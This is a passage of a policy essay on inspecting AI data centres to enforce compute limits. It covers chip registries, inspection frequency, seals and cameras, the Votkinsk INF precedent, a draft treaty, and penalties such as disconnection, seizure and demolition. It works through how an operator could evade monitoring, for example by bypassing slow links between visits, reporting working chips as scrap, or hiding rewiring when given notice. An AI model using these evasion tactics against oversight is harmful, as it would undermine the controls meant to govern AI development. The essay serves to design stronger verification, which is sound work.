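The factory is a good place to start counting because very few companies can make these chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes Nvidia's accelerators, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory they use. An inspector could count the chips as they leave the packaging plant, and a registry could then record each sale.

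The subtraction would have to be very accurate. If there were 10 million accelerators and one in a thousand were missing from the registry, those 10,000 chips could perform $10^{25}$ operations in a month at H100 speeds. Scrapped chips could create a bigger gap. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that one American supercomputing centre recorded, owners would retire 45,000 chips annually. Someone would have to confirm that these chips were broken. Otherwise, an operator could report working chips as scrap and build an undeclared site with them.

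A factory can also count its chips correctly but be wrong about who the customer is. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip it had made for Sophgo apparently turned up in an accelerator from Huawei, which is under American sanctions. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The November 2026 rule addresses this risk by giving chip factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show that an advanced chip for a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls.

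Factory tracking would miss accelerators sold before it began, unless their owners declared them or investigators could reconstruct the sales. It would also miss chips from any factory that didn't take part. China makes its own accelerators, and foreign inspectors could count those at the factory only if China let them in.

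## How long does a passed inspection stay true, and what would keep it true?

A steel beam that passes inspection will still be in place six months later, but a rack of accelerators may not be. Technicians swap failed parts every week, operators add racks in stages, and after perhaps five years they replace nearly everything. If a site with 100,000 accelerators replaces a fifth of them each year, about 55 new ones arrive every day. An inventory that was accurate on 1 January would be about a fifth wrong by the end of the year, even if nobody had cheated.

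### What building codes do about later changes

Building departments keep some control over a building after it opens. The International Code Council's *2024 International Existing Building Code* (2024) covers repairs, alterations, additions and changes of occupancy. An owner who wants to do substantial work applies for a new permit, and inspectors check that work.

The City of Chicago requires a permit to change the occupancy of an existing building. But under the 2024 model code, as the City of Knoxville (2024) quotes it, a change counts only where the code has stricter requirements for the new use, such as better fire protection or stronger floors. Replacing web servers with accelerators normally wouldn't count.

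Small electrical jobs are often exempt too. Ventura County, California, and Aspen, Colorado, require no electrical permit to plug approved portable equipment into an approved, permanently installed socket. A server with a plug arguably fits that description, though a rack wired directly into the building would not. The table shows what a typical American building department would probably require.

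| Change at the data centre | Permit | Claim that may stop being true |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a plug-in server with a faster one | None | Inventory |
| Remove 1,000 accelerators and sell them | None | Inventory |
| Rewire the links between pods | None in many places | Configuration |
| Switch from inference to training | None | Use |
| Add circuits or heavier cables | Electrical | Capacity |
| Add chillers or water pipes | Mechanical or plumbing | Capacity |
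| Build another hall | Building permit and new certificate of occupancy | Capacity, then inventory |

Existing permits would therefore help keep a capacity claim up to date, but they would not cover most changes that matter to an accelerator inspector.

Fire officials also return to many commercial buildings about once a year, without waiting for the owner to apply for anything. A fire inspector might notice that a hall has filled with new racks, but a year between visits is far too long if the rule limits computing.

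### What an operator can do between visits

Suppose inspectors visit a site with 10,000 H100s every 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. At $10^{15}$ operations per second and 40% of peak speed, the site can perform

$$10^4 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3 \times 10^{25}$$

operations between two visits. That is three times the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$. The operator would pass the threshold after 29 days and have two months left to put everything back.

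The table shows how long sites of different sizes take to reach a limit at the same 40% of peak speed. If visits are further apart than that, a site could complete a training run between them.

| Accelerators on site | $10^{25}$ on H100s | $10^{25}$ on GB200s | $10^{24}$ on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 289 days | 116 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 12 days | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 28 hours | 7 hours |

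More frequent visits alone don't reveal training, because training doesn't change the racks. They help when breaking the rule leaves a physical trace. For example, if the rule requires slow links between pods and inspectors visit monthly, the operator could bypass the links the day after a visit, train for 29 days and restore them before the next one. More frequent visits would leave less time to train between inspections.

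Surprise visits make that riskier. If inspectors come at random times, on average $v$ times a year, the chance that at least one visit falls within a violation lasting $L$ days is

$$1 - e^{-vL/365}$$

Four random visits a year would have a 27% chance of coinciding with the 29-day run, and twelve would have a 61% chance. To reach 95%, inspectors would have to come about 38 times a year, or roughly every ten days. Four visits on dates the operator knew in advance would have almost no chance.

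The amount of notice before an inspection also matters. If the operator had bypassed the slow links with one cable at each of 80 pods, a technician who took five minutes per cable could remove them all in under seven hours, so 24 hours' notice would be enough to hide the violation. Bringing back 1,000 accelerators from another country in a day would be much harder, so short-notice visits work better against missing hardware than against rewiring.

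### Seals, cameras and registries

The alternative is to monitor the site continuously between inspections, using cameras, seals, meters or resident staff. Scher and Thiergart suggest pointing security cameras at the chips and controlling the perimeter when routine visits are too infrequent to catch an operator moving chips and using them elsewhere.

A seal is a tag, wire or sticker that nobody can remove and replace without leaving a mark. If an inspector finds a broken seal at the next visit, they know that someone has opened a door or a box. An ordinary seal doesn't record when this happened or what the person did, though some electronic ones record the time. Scher and Thiergart point out that signs of tampering only help to detect a violation, so an authority must also be ready to act on them.

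If inspectors sealed every rack in a working hall, staff would constantly have to break the seals to make repairs. One American supercomputing centre recorded a replacement rate of 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 100,000 accelerators would have about nine failures a week that required someone to open a rack. Fans, pumps and cables fail too. Seals could be more useful on things that nobody normally needs to touch, such as spare conduits, unused maintenance ports, crates in storage and the switch that controls a slow link.

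Cameras could cover the racks that technicians do have to open. A camera with a good view of an aisle can show who opened a rack and what they carried away, and the inspectorate can compare this with the repair log. Cameras on loading docks can catch deliveries that the operator didn't declare. But the inspectorate has to control the footage. In the Super Micro case, surveillance cameras allegedly recorded men packing replica servers for an inspection, but that didn't stop them.

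The IAEA shows that such monitoring can work on a large scale. Scher and colleagues quote its figures of over 1,400 surveillance cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and more than 23,000 seals. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it covers more than 1,300 facilities, an average of about one camera per facility. A data centre with 20 halls would probably need dozens of cameras, because people and equipment pass through it every day.

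Seals and cameras don't help much once an accelerator has left the building. To track chips after that, Scher and Thiergart propose a registry of owners and locations, which operators would update when a chip changes hands. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. But an operator who secretly sells 1,000 accelerators will leave them on the registry, so inspectors would still have to check a sample of the hardware.

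### The gate at Votkinsk

American inspectors spent 13 years watching the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, near the Ural Mountains, without the right to go inside. They were there under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The two countries signed it on 8 December 1987, and it took effect on 1 June 1988, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty*.

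The factory had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three. The second stage was 2.87 metres long in the SS-20 and 3.07 metres long in the SS-25. The inspectors had to be able to find differences like these inside a closed canister.

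According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, up to 30 inspectors could live at the site and watch it 24 hours a day. They could weigh, measure and X-ray any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile. Eight times a year, they could also choose a missile and have its canister opened. *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, also from the Federation, recounts that the inspectors began patrolling the 4.7-kilometre perimeter on their first day and always worked in pairs. Soviet escorts attended every measurement, and each side kept an original of the monthly report.

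The inspectors' most important equipment, an X-ray system called CargoScan, was very late. By June 1989 they had traffic gates, television cameras and infrared sensors that measured the outline of passing vehicles, but CargoScan was still not ready. Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents first, and later the equipment and the procedures for using it. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that the Americans had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill", and that complicated instruments had caused delays.

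The dispute over CargoScan escalated on 1 March 1990, when a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American commander asked to scan it, but the Soviet side had not yet agreed that the system was ready. The railcar stood in a building in the American compound, under constant watch, until 9 March, when plant officials announced they were moving it out. The Americans took photographs and had the canister opened. Two more railcars left that day without a scan, despite American objections.

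James Baker, the US Secretary of State, protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes to the procedures, and the scanner was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Until then, the inspectors had relied for about 20 months on tape measures, their own eyes and the right to open a few canisters. The monitoring nevertheless continued until the inspection rights expired on 31 May 2001, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Making the World Safer*.

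A monitored gate would suit a data centre in some ways, because the building has few entrances, guards already control them, and inspectors who stay outside learn very little about the operator's work. The CargoScan dispute suggests that both sides should approve and test the equipment before the rules take effect, and that inspectors need a simple substitute if a machine fails or the operator objects to it.

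The small size of the hardware is a bigger problem. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, where 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week. They could concentrate on the few that carried something at least as big as a missile stage, which was over three metres long and a metre across, but an accelerator fits in a rucksack. Removing 1,000 H100s in their servers would mean moving 125 machines weighing about 16 tonnes in total, which guards could hardly miss. But staff could take the accelerators out of the servers and carry them away, five at a time, in 200 trips. Guards at a data centre gate would therefore need to X-ray bags going in and out.

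At Votkinsk, a banned missile also had to pass through the gate before an army could use it. A data-centre operator can train a forbidden model without moving any hardware and send it out over a fibre-optic cable. Monitoring the gate can keep a count of accelerators up to date, but it provides almost no evidence of how they are used.

### Continuous verification in a draft treaty

The fullest proposal for monitoring AI data centres comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Countries would have 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared facilities and register the type, number, location and connections of the chips, with serial numbers where available.

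Each country would update its register at least every 90 days. That is as long as the gap in the example above, but the draft doesn't rely on the updates alone. A country would have to give at least 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any AI chips, and inspectors could watch the move. Broken chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body had arranged for someone to certify their destruction. This would address the problem of working chips reported as scrap.

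The declared facilities would have to accept continuous verification on site. Scher and colleagues list inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic among the possible methods. Operators might also have to declare their workloads, and inspectors could re-run some of them. Many of these methods for checking how chips are used are still unreliable. If the technical body decides it can't get enough assurance about some chips, the draft therefore requires the operator to switch them off and inspectors to keep verifying that they are off.

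Switched-off chips are the easiest to monitor. An inspector can seal the circuit breakers and check that the power meter stays near zero, without learning anything about the operator's models. But the operator would lose all the income from the hardware, so companies would have a strong reason to help develop better monitoring methods.

Scher and colleagues cite two American precedents for keeping government inspectors at private businesses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, and meat companies can't slaughter animals unless federal inspection staff are present. Placing two residents at each of 50 data centres would take 100 inspectors. Staffing those sites like Votkinsk would take 1,500, more than five times the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. Two people can't watch a gate day and night, but they can enter any hall on any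 working day, and cameras can cover the rest of the time.

Under the draft, a country that receives credible information about a suspected violation elsewhere could demand a visit, called a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

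The weak point of challenge inspections is that they need the consensus of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Andersson Sundén and colleagues warn that countries have tended not to demand challenge inspections when a great power backs the suspect. They would let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make an accusation.

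Automatic triggers would need to be very accurate. At the 5% monthly false-alarm rate assumed earlier for power analysis, a country with 100 honest sites would face about 60 needless inspections a year, three times the draft's limit.

### Who would do the inspecting

Andersson Sundén and colleagues, in a study for Uppsala University, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. They found that countries inspected each other, set up a new organisation to do it, or borrowed inspectors from an existing one. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, inspectors came from an institution 47% of the time. Institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

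The Uppsala team concludes that an AI treaty with many member countries would need a new inspectorate, modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The inspectorate would rely mainly on continuous data, such as power use and chip exports, and send people to investigate anomalies, answer requests from member countries and make routine visits to the most important sites.

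The figures show which arrangements countries have accepted, but not which caught the most cheating. They also suggest a different arrangement for an agreement limited to the United States and China, where the usual practice would be for each to inspect the other. The MIRI draft combines the two models. An international technical body would coordinate the work, and the United States and China would each run an independent verification effort.

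A country that only wanted to regulate its own data centres would have other choices of inspector. Local building officials already have a right of entry and hold the permits for power and cooling. But few know much about accelerators, and a town that depends on a data centre for tax revenue might not want to find violations there. Export officers know more about the chips, but the American bureau has few staff to spare, and its job is to track exports. A national inspectorate seems more practical, especially if building departments had to send it every permit for new transformers or chillers at a data centre.

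Governments can set up such a body quickly when they want to. The United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency for the INF Treaty, and its first team reached Votkinsk less than seven months after the signing. Some 300 government employees from military and civilian agencies practised for three months before the inspections began, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Teams Ready to Monitor Soviet INF Compliance*. The agency expected to spend $82.9 million on verification that year. The inspectors at Votkinsk included technicians, linguists and medical staff from a private contractor.

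Keeping good inspectors may be harder than finding them. AI companies pay several times what international inspectors earn, and the OPCW limits staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. Experience may also go out of date faster in AI. The OPCW's procedures from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have hardly changed, whereas the Uppsala team expects AI capabilities to change every 6 to 24 months. The skills needed to count and seal hardware should last longer than those needed to interpret what it computes.

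Inspectors' living conditions matter too. A nurse who worked at Votkinsk described 12-hour shifts, day and night, and 30 people confined to about two and a half acres. They had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave, and were often refused. Most data centres are in more convenient places, but an inspector from a rival country would probably face similar restrictions.

### Protecting the operator's secrets

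The restrictions at Votkinsk were partly meant to prevent spying, and data centre operators have just as much to protect. Even a trillion-parameter model fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector could also learn how the operator connects its accelerators, or how many a particular customer rents. A camera meant to watch only a rack might also film a screen.

Scher and colleagues would forbid inspectors to take data or storage devices out of a facility where they supervise training. The technical body would have to protect commercial and state secrets. At sites that matter for national security, it could use more automated monitoring and give foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues admit that countries might see these differences as unfair. A government might also put forbidden work in the buildings where inspectors had the least access.

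These protections are hard to reconcile with the draft's requirement that the technical body pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A French company that declared its chips and workloads would therefore be giving that information to two foreign governments that have their own AI companies to support. Sharing only the result of each check would protect the company better, but both governments would then have to trust the technical body's judgement, which the draft is designed to avoid.

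Inspectors can reduce the problem by collecting less. A camera can point at a door instead of a desk, and a meter can report only whether power use stayed below the agreed limit. The inspectorate could also bring two identical copies of a device, let the operator choose one to take apart and check for a hidden transmitter, and then install the other. These precautions work well for seals, gates and power meters, but they are much harder to apply to workload records, because an inspector can't tell whether a training run was allowed without learning something about it.

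## Would demolition work as a sanction?

Finding hidden accelerators or a forbidden link between pods achieves little unless the operator is then penalised. Building departments can, as a last resort, have a building demolished. This threat is weaker than it sounds against a data centre, because authorities rarely demolish a building once it is in use, and the operator could first move out the accelerators, which cost about twice as much as the building. Cutting the power or confiscating the chips would usually hurt the operator more and could happen sooner.

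### From a notice to a wrecking crew

American building departments usually start by telling the owner in writing what to correct. They can also halt work that is dangerous or breaks the code. Under Easton, Maryland's *Stop Work Order*, work must stop immediately, and the order must give the reason, the conditions for restarting and the owner's right to appeal. The department can also refuse a certificate of occupancy, which leaves the owner paying for a building that nobody may use.

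Fines tend to be small. The City of Dallas' *Ordinance No. 32421* (2023), which adopts the model building code with local changes, caps the penalty at $2,000. Some cities treat each day of a violation as a separate offence, but even daily fines of that size would matter little to a data centre's operator. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 71,400 H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each. If each earned $2 an hour, the site would take in $3.4 million a day, or $2,000 about every 50 seconds.

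Losing electricity is far more serious, and officials' powers to disconnect a building vary. Under Snohomish County's *Authority to disconnect service utilities*, the official may disconnect utilities to remove an immediate hazard, or if someone made the connection without approval. The City of Boise's *IRC One-and-Two-Family Dwelling Building Code Amendment* is broader. If someone uses a building in breach of the code or another law the city enforces, the official may order the use stopped, the building vacated and the utilities disconnected. Boise wrote this for houses, but a legislature could copy the wording for data centres.

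Demolition usually takes longer. Under a code on file in Everett, Washington, if an owner ignores a notice, the official asks the local government's lawyers to go to court for correction, removal or an end to occupancy. Henderson County's *Unsafe Structures and Equipment* provides for condemning unlawful structures as well as unsafe ones, but a condemned building may still be repairable. The enforcement chapter of the *2021 International Building Code* is "largely concerned with maintaining 'due process of law'". Unless the building is an immediate danger, the owner normally gets notice, a hearing and a chance to make repairs before demolition.

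England's *Building Act 1984*, as amended after the Grenfell fire, has similar steps. A compliance notice sets a deadline for fixing a violation, and a stop notice halts the work. Anyone who ignores either can be fined, jailed for up to two years, or both. A section 36 notice requires the owner to pull down the offending work or, if they prefer, alter it so that it complies. If the owner does neither within 28 days, the authority may do the job itself and recover the cost. It can serve this notice up to ten years after the work was completed.

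The authority can't use a section 36 notice against ordinary work that followed the plans it approved. It would have to ask a court for an injunction, and the court could order the authority to compensate the owner. An accelerator code would probably need similar protection, because operators have little reason to submit honest plans if approval gives them no security. But an authority that approved a bad network layout might then have to pay to get it changed.

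English statistics suggest that authorities rarely use even the middle steps. The figures cover planning authorities, which decide what may be built and where, but not building control, which checks how it is built. Between January and March 2026, planning authorities issued 1,435 enforcement notices, about one for every 48 planning decisions, according to the housing ministry's *Planning applications in England* (2026). They issued only 91 stop notices and temporary stop notices, and courts granted nine injunctions. The release doesn't count demolitions, and an enforcement notice may concern something as small as a fence.

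### Noida, Woolwich and Las Vegas

In Noida, near Delhi, the authorities did demolish two large towers, but it took eight years. The developer, Supertech, had built the towers, each about 30 storeys high, on land that earlier plans showed as a garden for the neighbouring flats. Residents of those flats went to court, and the Allahabad High Court ordered the demolition in April 2014. India's Supreme Court upheld the order on 31 August 2021, finding that the towers were too close to the next block, that Supertech had not obtained the existing flat owners' consent, and that planning officials had colluded with the company. The court allowed three months for the demolition, but engineers didn't blow up the towers, which had no residents, until 28 August 2022.

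Mast Quay II, a pair of towers in Woolwich, south-east London, had tenants and is still standing. Comer Homes finished the 204 flats in February 2023 and let them even though the council had warned it to wait until an investigation ended, according to the Royal Borough of Greenwich's *Mast Quay developers Comer Homes Group ordered to pay council £7.82 million*. On 25 September 2023 the council ordered the company to demolish the whole development within 12 months. The council had concluded that the towers differed so much from the approved design that they had no planning permission, and the developer later accepted this. The differences included missing roof gardens, no children's play area and flats that wheelchair users could not get into.

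The developer appealed, and a planning inspector heard 25 expert witnesses in the summer of 2024. FTB Chambers, two of whose barristers had acted for the council, describes his decision of 9 January 2025 in *Mast Quay Phase II Appeal Decision* (2025). The inspector granted permission with 50 conditions, including the replacement of the building's orange cladding. The developer must also pay the council £7.82 million. The inspector kept the demolition notice in force in case the developer breaks a condition, but extended the time to comply with it from 12 months to 36.

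Nearly 16 months passed between the council's notice and the decision. In that time, a data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations about 16 times.

Some of the reasons for the delay would apply to a data centre too. The council asked for accurate drawings of the finished building in March 2023, but the final set arrived on 9 August 2024, after the inquiry had opened. An operator could also stall over its inventory. Building control inspected the towers during construction, but its job did not include looking for departures from planning permission. The BBC's *Woolwich tower blocks no longer to be demolished* reports that the planning inspector thought the construction would have been "visually obvious". By the time the council acted, people were living in the towers. According to Greenwich Wire (2025), many residents supported the developer,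 and one warned the inquiry of a "political backlash" if demolition went ahead.

In deciding how much the developer could afford to pay towards affordable housing, the inspector ignored the money it had already spent on construction. He reasoned that counting this money would give developers an incentive to build first and ask for permission later. An accelerator authority would want to copy this ruling, because a data centre operator should not be able to argue that it has spent too much on its accelerators to switch them off.

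MGM wanted to demolish its Harmon tower in Las Vegas, where inspectors had approved defective steel, so the demolition was not really a punishment. The county had pressed for a solution after engineers warned in 2011 that a strong earthquake could bring the tower down, but MGM needed a court's permission to demolish it because the building was evidence in its lawsuit against the builder. Contractors took it apart floor by floor in 2014 and 2015, at least six years after the defects came to light. Accelerators and the logs on their servers could also be evidence, so an authority that razed a data centre quickly might destroy evidence it needed for its own case.

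### How large the threat has to be

An operator that cares only about money will be deterred if

$$d \cdot e \cdot L > G$$

where $d$ is the chance that inspectors detect the violation, $e$ is the chance that the authority then carries out the penalty, $L$ is the operator's loss and $G$ is its gain from cheating.

As of 2026, a data centre without its computing equipment costs very roughly $11 million per megawatt of IT power. Perhaps a quarter of that pays for the structure, and most of the rest pays for electrical and cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,250 each. At 714 H100s per megawatt, the accelerators cost about $22 million per megawatt, twice as much as the rest of the data centre. The newer GB200 racks sell for roughly $3 million to $4 million each, or $23 million to $30 million per megawatt.

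Suppose the operator of a 100-megawatt site wants to bypass the slow links between its pods for 29 days to train a forbidden model that it values at $100 million. With four random inspections a year, the chance that one falls within those 29 days is 27%. The table is based on H100s and leaves out the time an operator would lose by having to move.

| Penalty | Loss if imposed | Loss multiplied by 27% | How often the authority must follow through |
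|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of $2,000 a day for a year | $0.7 million | $0.2 million | Not enough even if certain |
| Demolition after the operator removes the accelerators, power equipment and cooling | $275 million | $74 million | Not enough even if certain |
| Demolition after the operator removes only the accelerators | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 34% of the time |
| A year without power | $1.25 billion | $340 million | 30% of the time |
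| Loss of all the accelerators | $2.2 billion | $600 million | 17% of the time |

The last column matters most, because the three cases give little reason to expect that an authority would demolish a working data centre a third of the time. If it did so one time in ten, the expected loss would be only $30 million. A year without power, imposed half the time, would bring an expected loss of about $170 million, which would be enough to deter. An authority is also more likely to use a penalty it can reverse, so the threat of cutting power may well deter more than the threat of demolition.

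None of these penalties would work if the gain were very large. At the same rate of detection, deterring a company or government that valued the forbidden model at $10 billion would take a penalty of at least $37 billion, even if punishment were certain once a violation was detected. The whole site cost about $3.3 billion. No penalty on the site could deter such an operator, so inspections have to prevent the training run or interrupt it early. Personal penalties such as prison might still influence the managers and engineers of a private company.

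### Moving out before the bulldozers arrive

The 71,400 H100s would fill about 8,900 servers weighing 1,160 tonnes. At 45 packed servers per lorry, the owner could remove them in about 200 trips, or seven a day during the 28 days allowed in England for complying with a section 36 notice. An authority that wanted to destroy a site's computing capacity would therefore have to guard the loading docks from the moment it served the notice. It would then control the accelerators and could stop anyone using them without knocking down the building.

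Losing the site would still harm the operator, who would need somewhere else to run the accelerators. A new building with a new grid connection can easily take two years or more. Over two years, the operator would lose about $2.5 billion in income from the accelerators, more than they cost, and newer models would make them less valuable. This delay is the best argument for demolition, because it could make the operator's loss several times the price of the building.

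However, the delay could be much shorter. A delay of 122 days, the time xAI took to get Colossus running in a converted factory, would cost this operator about $420 million. An operator with spare space at another site would lose even less. Demolition also leaves the substation and the right to draw power in place, unless the authority or the utility takes those away too. If most of the harm comes from losing electricity, the authority can disconnect the site instead. That takes effect the same day, and the authority can undo it if it has made a mistake.

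### Penalties aimed at the power and the chips

**Refusal to energise.** The best time to withhold electricity is before a hall opens, when it has no customers to protest. An inspector could keep each hall's circuit breakers locked until its accelerators had passed the inventory check. Local governments already find it easier to refuse data centres early. Arnold & Porter's *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless* (2026) cites a tracker that counted 80 new local moratoria on data centres in June 2026, compared with 59 in all of 2025. Inspectors would still face considerable pressure, because a finished 100-megawatt site loses $3.4 million for every day it stands idle.

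Once a site is running, the authority could disconnect the power to a single hall without affecting the others. The order would have to cover batteries and generators as well as the grid, and inspectors would need to seal the breakers. Innocent customers might need some hours to move their work elsewhere, but a dishonest operator could use those hours to copy a forbidden model to another country, which might take less than a minute. Disconnection can stop a training run, but no penalty on hardware can take back a finished model.

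**Seizure.** Seizing the accelerators is the only option here that would cost the operator more than losing the building and also stop it from using them elsewhere. Governments already seize smuggled goods. In December 2025, American prosecutors announced that they had seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash in one smuggling case. Seizing a whole data centre would be harder because the accelerators may belong to a leasing company or secure a bank loan, so the loss could fall on someone who did nothing wrong. Lenders might then monitor borrowers more closely, which would help inspectors. But if a wrongly accused operator got its chips back after three years, they would have lost most of their value.

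Seizure also suits small sites. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow at most sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. That many fit in two servers, and demolishing an office block over two servers would be disproportionate.

**Supervised destruction.** Arms control provides a precedent for destroying equipment while the other side watches. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, mostly by burning, exploding or crushing them. Each country could first remove and keep the nuclear warhead and guidance system, which were among the most valuable parts, much as demolition would spare the accelerators. The treaty shows that inspectors can verify destruction, but because both sides had agreed to the reductions, it doesn't show that a country would accept destruction as a punishment.

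Accelerators are easy to shred, but the inspector has to make sure they are real. An operator ordered to destroy 10,000 of them could hand over 10,000 replicas and keep the originals. The inspector should therefore start up and test a random sample, then watch the whole batch until it is shredded. Destruction makes the most sense for hardware that no lawful owner could safely keep, such as chips altered to defeat a built-in limit. Selling ordinary accelerators to a compliant operator would punish the cheat just as much and waste less.

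A treaty authority could not send bailiffs into a country that refused to admit them. Scher and colleagues would rely on economic sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and on disrupting the dangerous project if necessary. They don't expect a court to enforce the rules against a government.

### xAI's turbines in Mississippi

A dispute over gas turbines shows how hard it can be to enforce a rule once an AI data centre depends on breaking it. The turbines are in Southaven, Mississippi, and power Colossus 2, xAI's data centre across the state line in Memphis. On 14 April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act. According to Stan's *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026), the complaint alleges that the companies installed at least 27 turbines, with a combined capacity of 495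 megawatts, between August and December 2025 without air permits. Arnold & Porter, writing in August, give the alleged number as more than 33.

xAI says it relied on the state regulator, which told it in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt. The regulator considered them mobile because they sat on trailers, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency also published a rule with looser standards for some temporary turbines, and a conditional exclusion for those that count as mobile.

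The Justice Department then asked the court to dismiss the case, citing military operations that xAI supports. It argued that letting private citizens continue over the government's objections would be unconstitutional. *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims* (Jones, 2026) reports that Judge Debra Brown refused on 19 October. On 30 October she also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, and ruled that the plant is not exempt as a mobile source. She accepted that the regulator had told xAI otherwise, but held that the regulator's view did not bind the court. Neither ruling decided whether xAI must pay a penalty.

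By then the first turbines had been in place for over a year. If each H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts of site power, 495 megawatts is enough for 330,000 of them, which could perform $10^{25}$ operations in less than a day.

The NAACP is asking for up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court treated each of the 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $3.4 million a day, far more than any building fine. But 330,000 accelerators earning $2 an hour each would bring in nearly $16 million a day, so the maximum penalty would take just over a fifth of the operator's income. If the court counted the whole plant as a single violation, the penalty would take less than 1% of that income. The NAACP also wants the court to order pollution controls, which could matter more than the money.

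This dispute is about air pollution, and xAI may still win, but it suggests that an accelerator authority could not count on its own government's support against a company doing military work. In Southaven, enforcement has depended on a law that lets private citizens sue. In *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026), Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, calls such lawsuits an "essential backstop" when regulators fail to act. They would be less useful for enforcing accelerator rules, because neighbours can see and hear turbines but can't count chips in a closed rack. An employee who knew about a violation would be better placed to sue, if the law allowed it.

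An authority could also collect the money before the site became valuable. Many places require mining companies to deposit a bond before they dig, and the companies lose it if they don't restore the land. A data centre operator could deposit one before its first hall receives power. In the example above, deterring a gain of $100 million with a 27% chance of detection would take a bond of about $370 million, or 11% of the cost of the site. The operator would then have to go to court to get its money back, and delay would not hurt the authority. A bond would not help much if the government holding it wanted the violation to continue.
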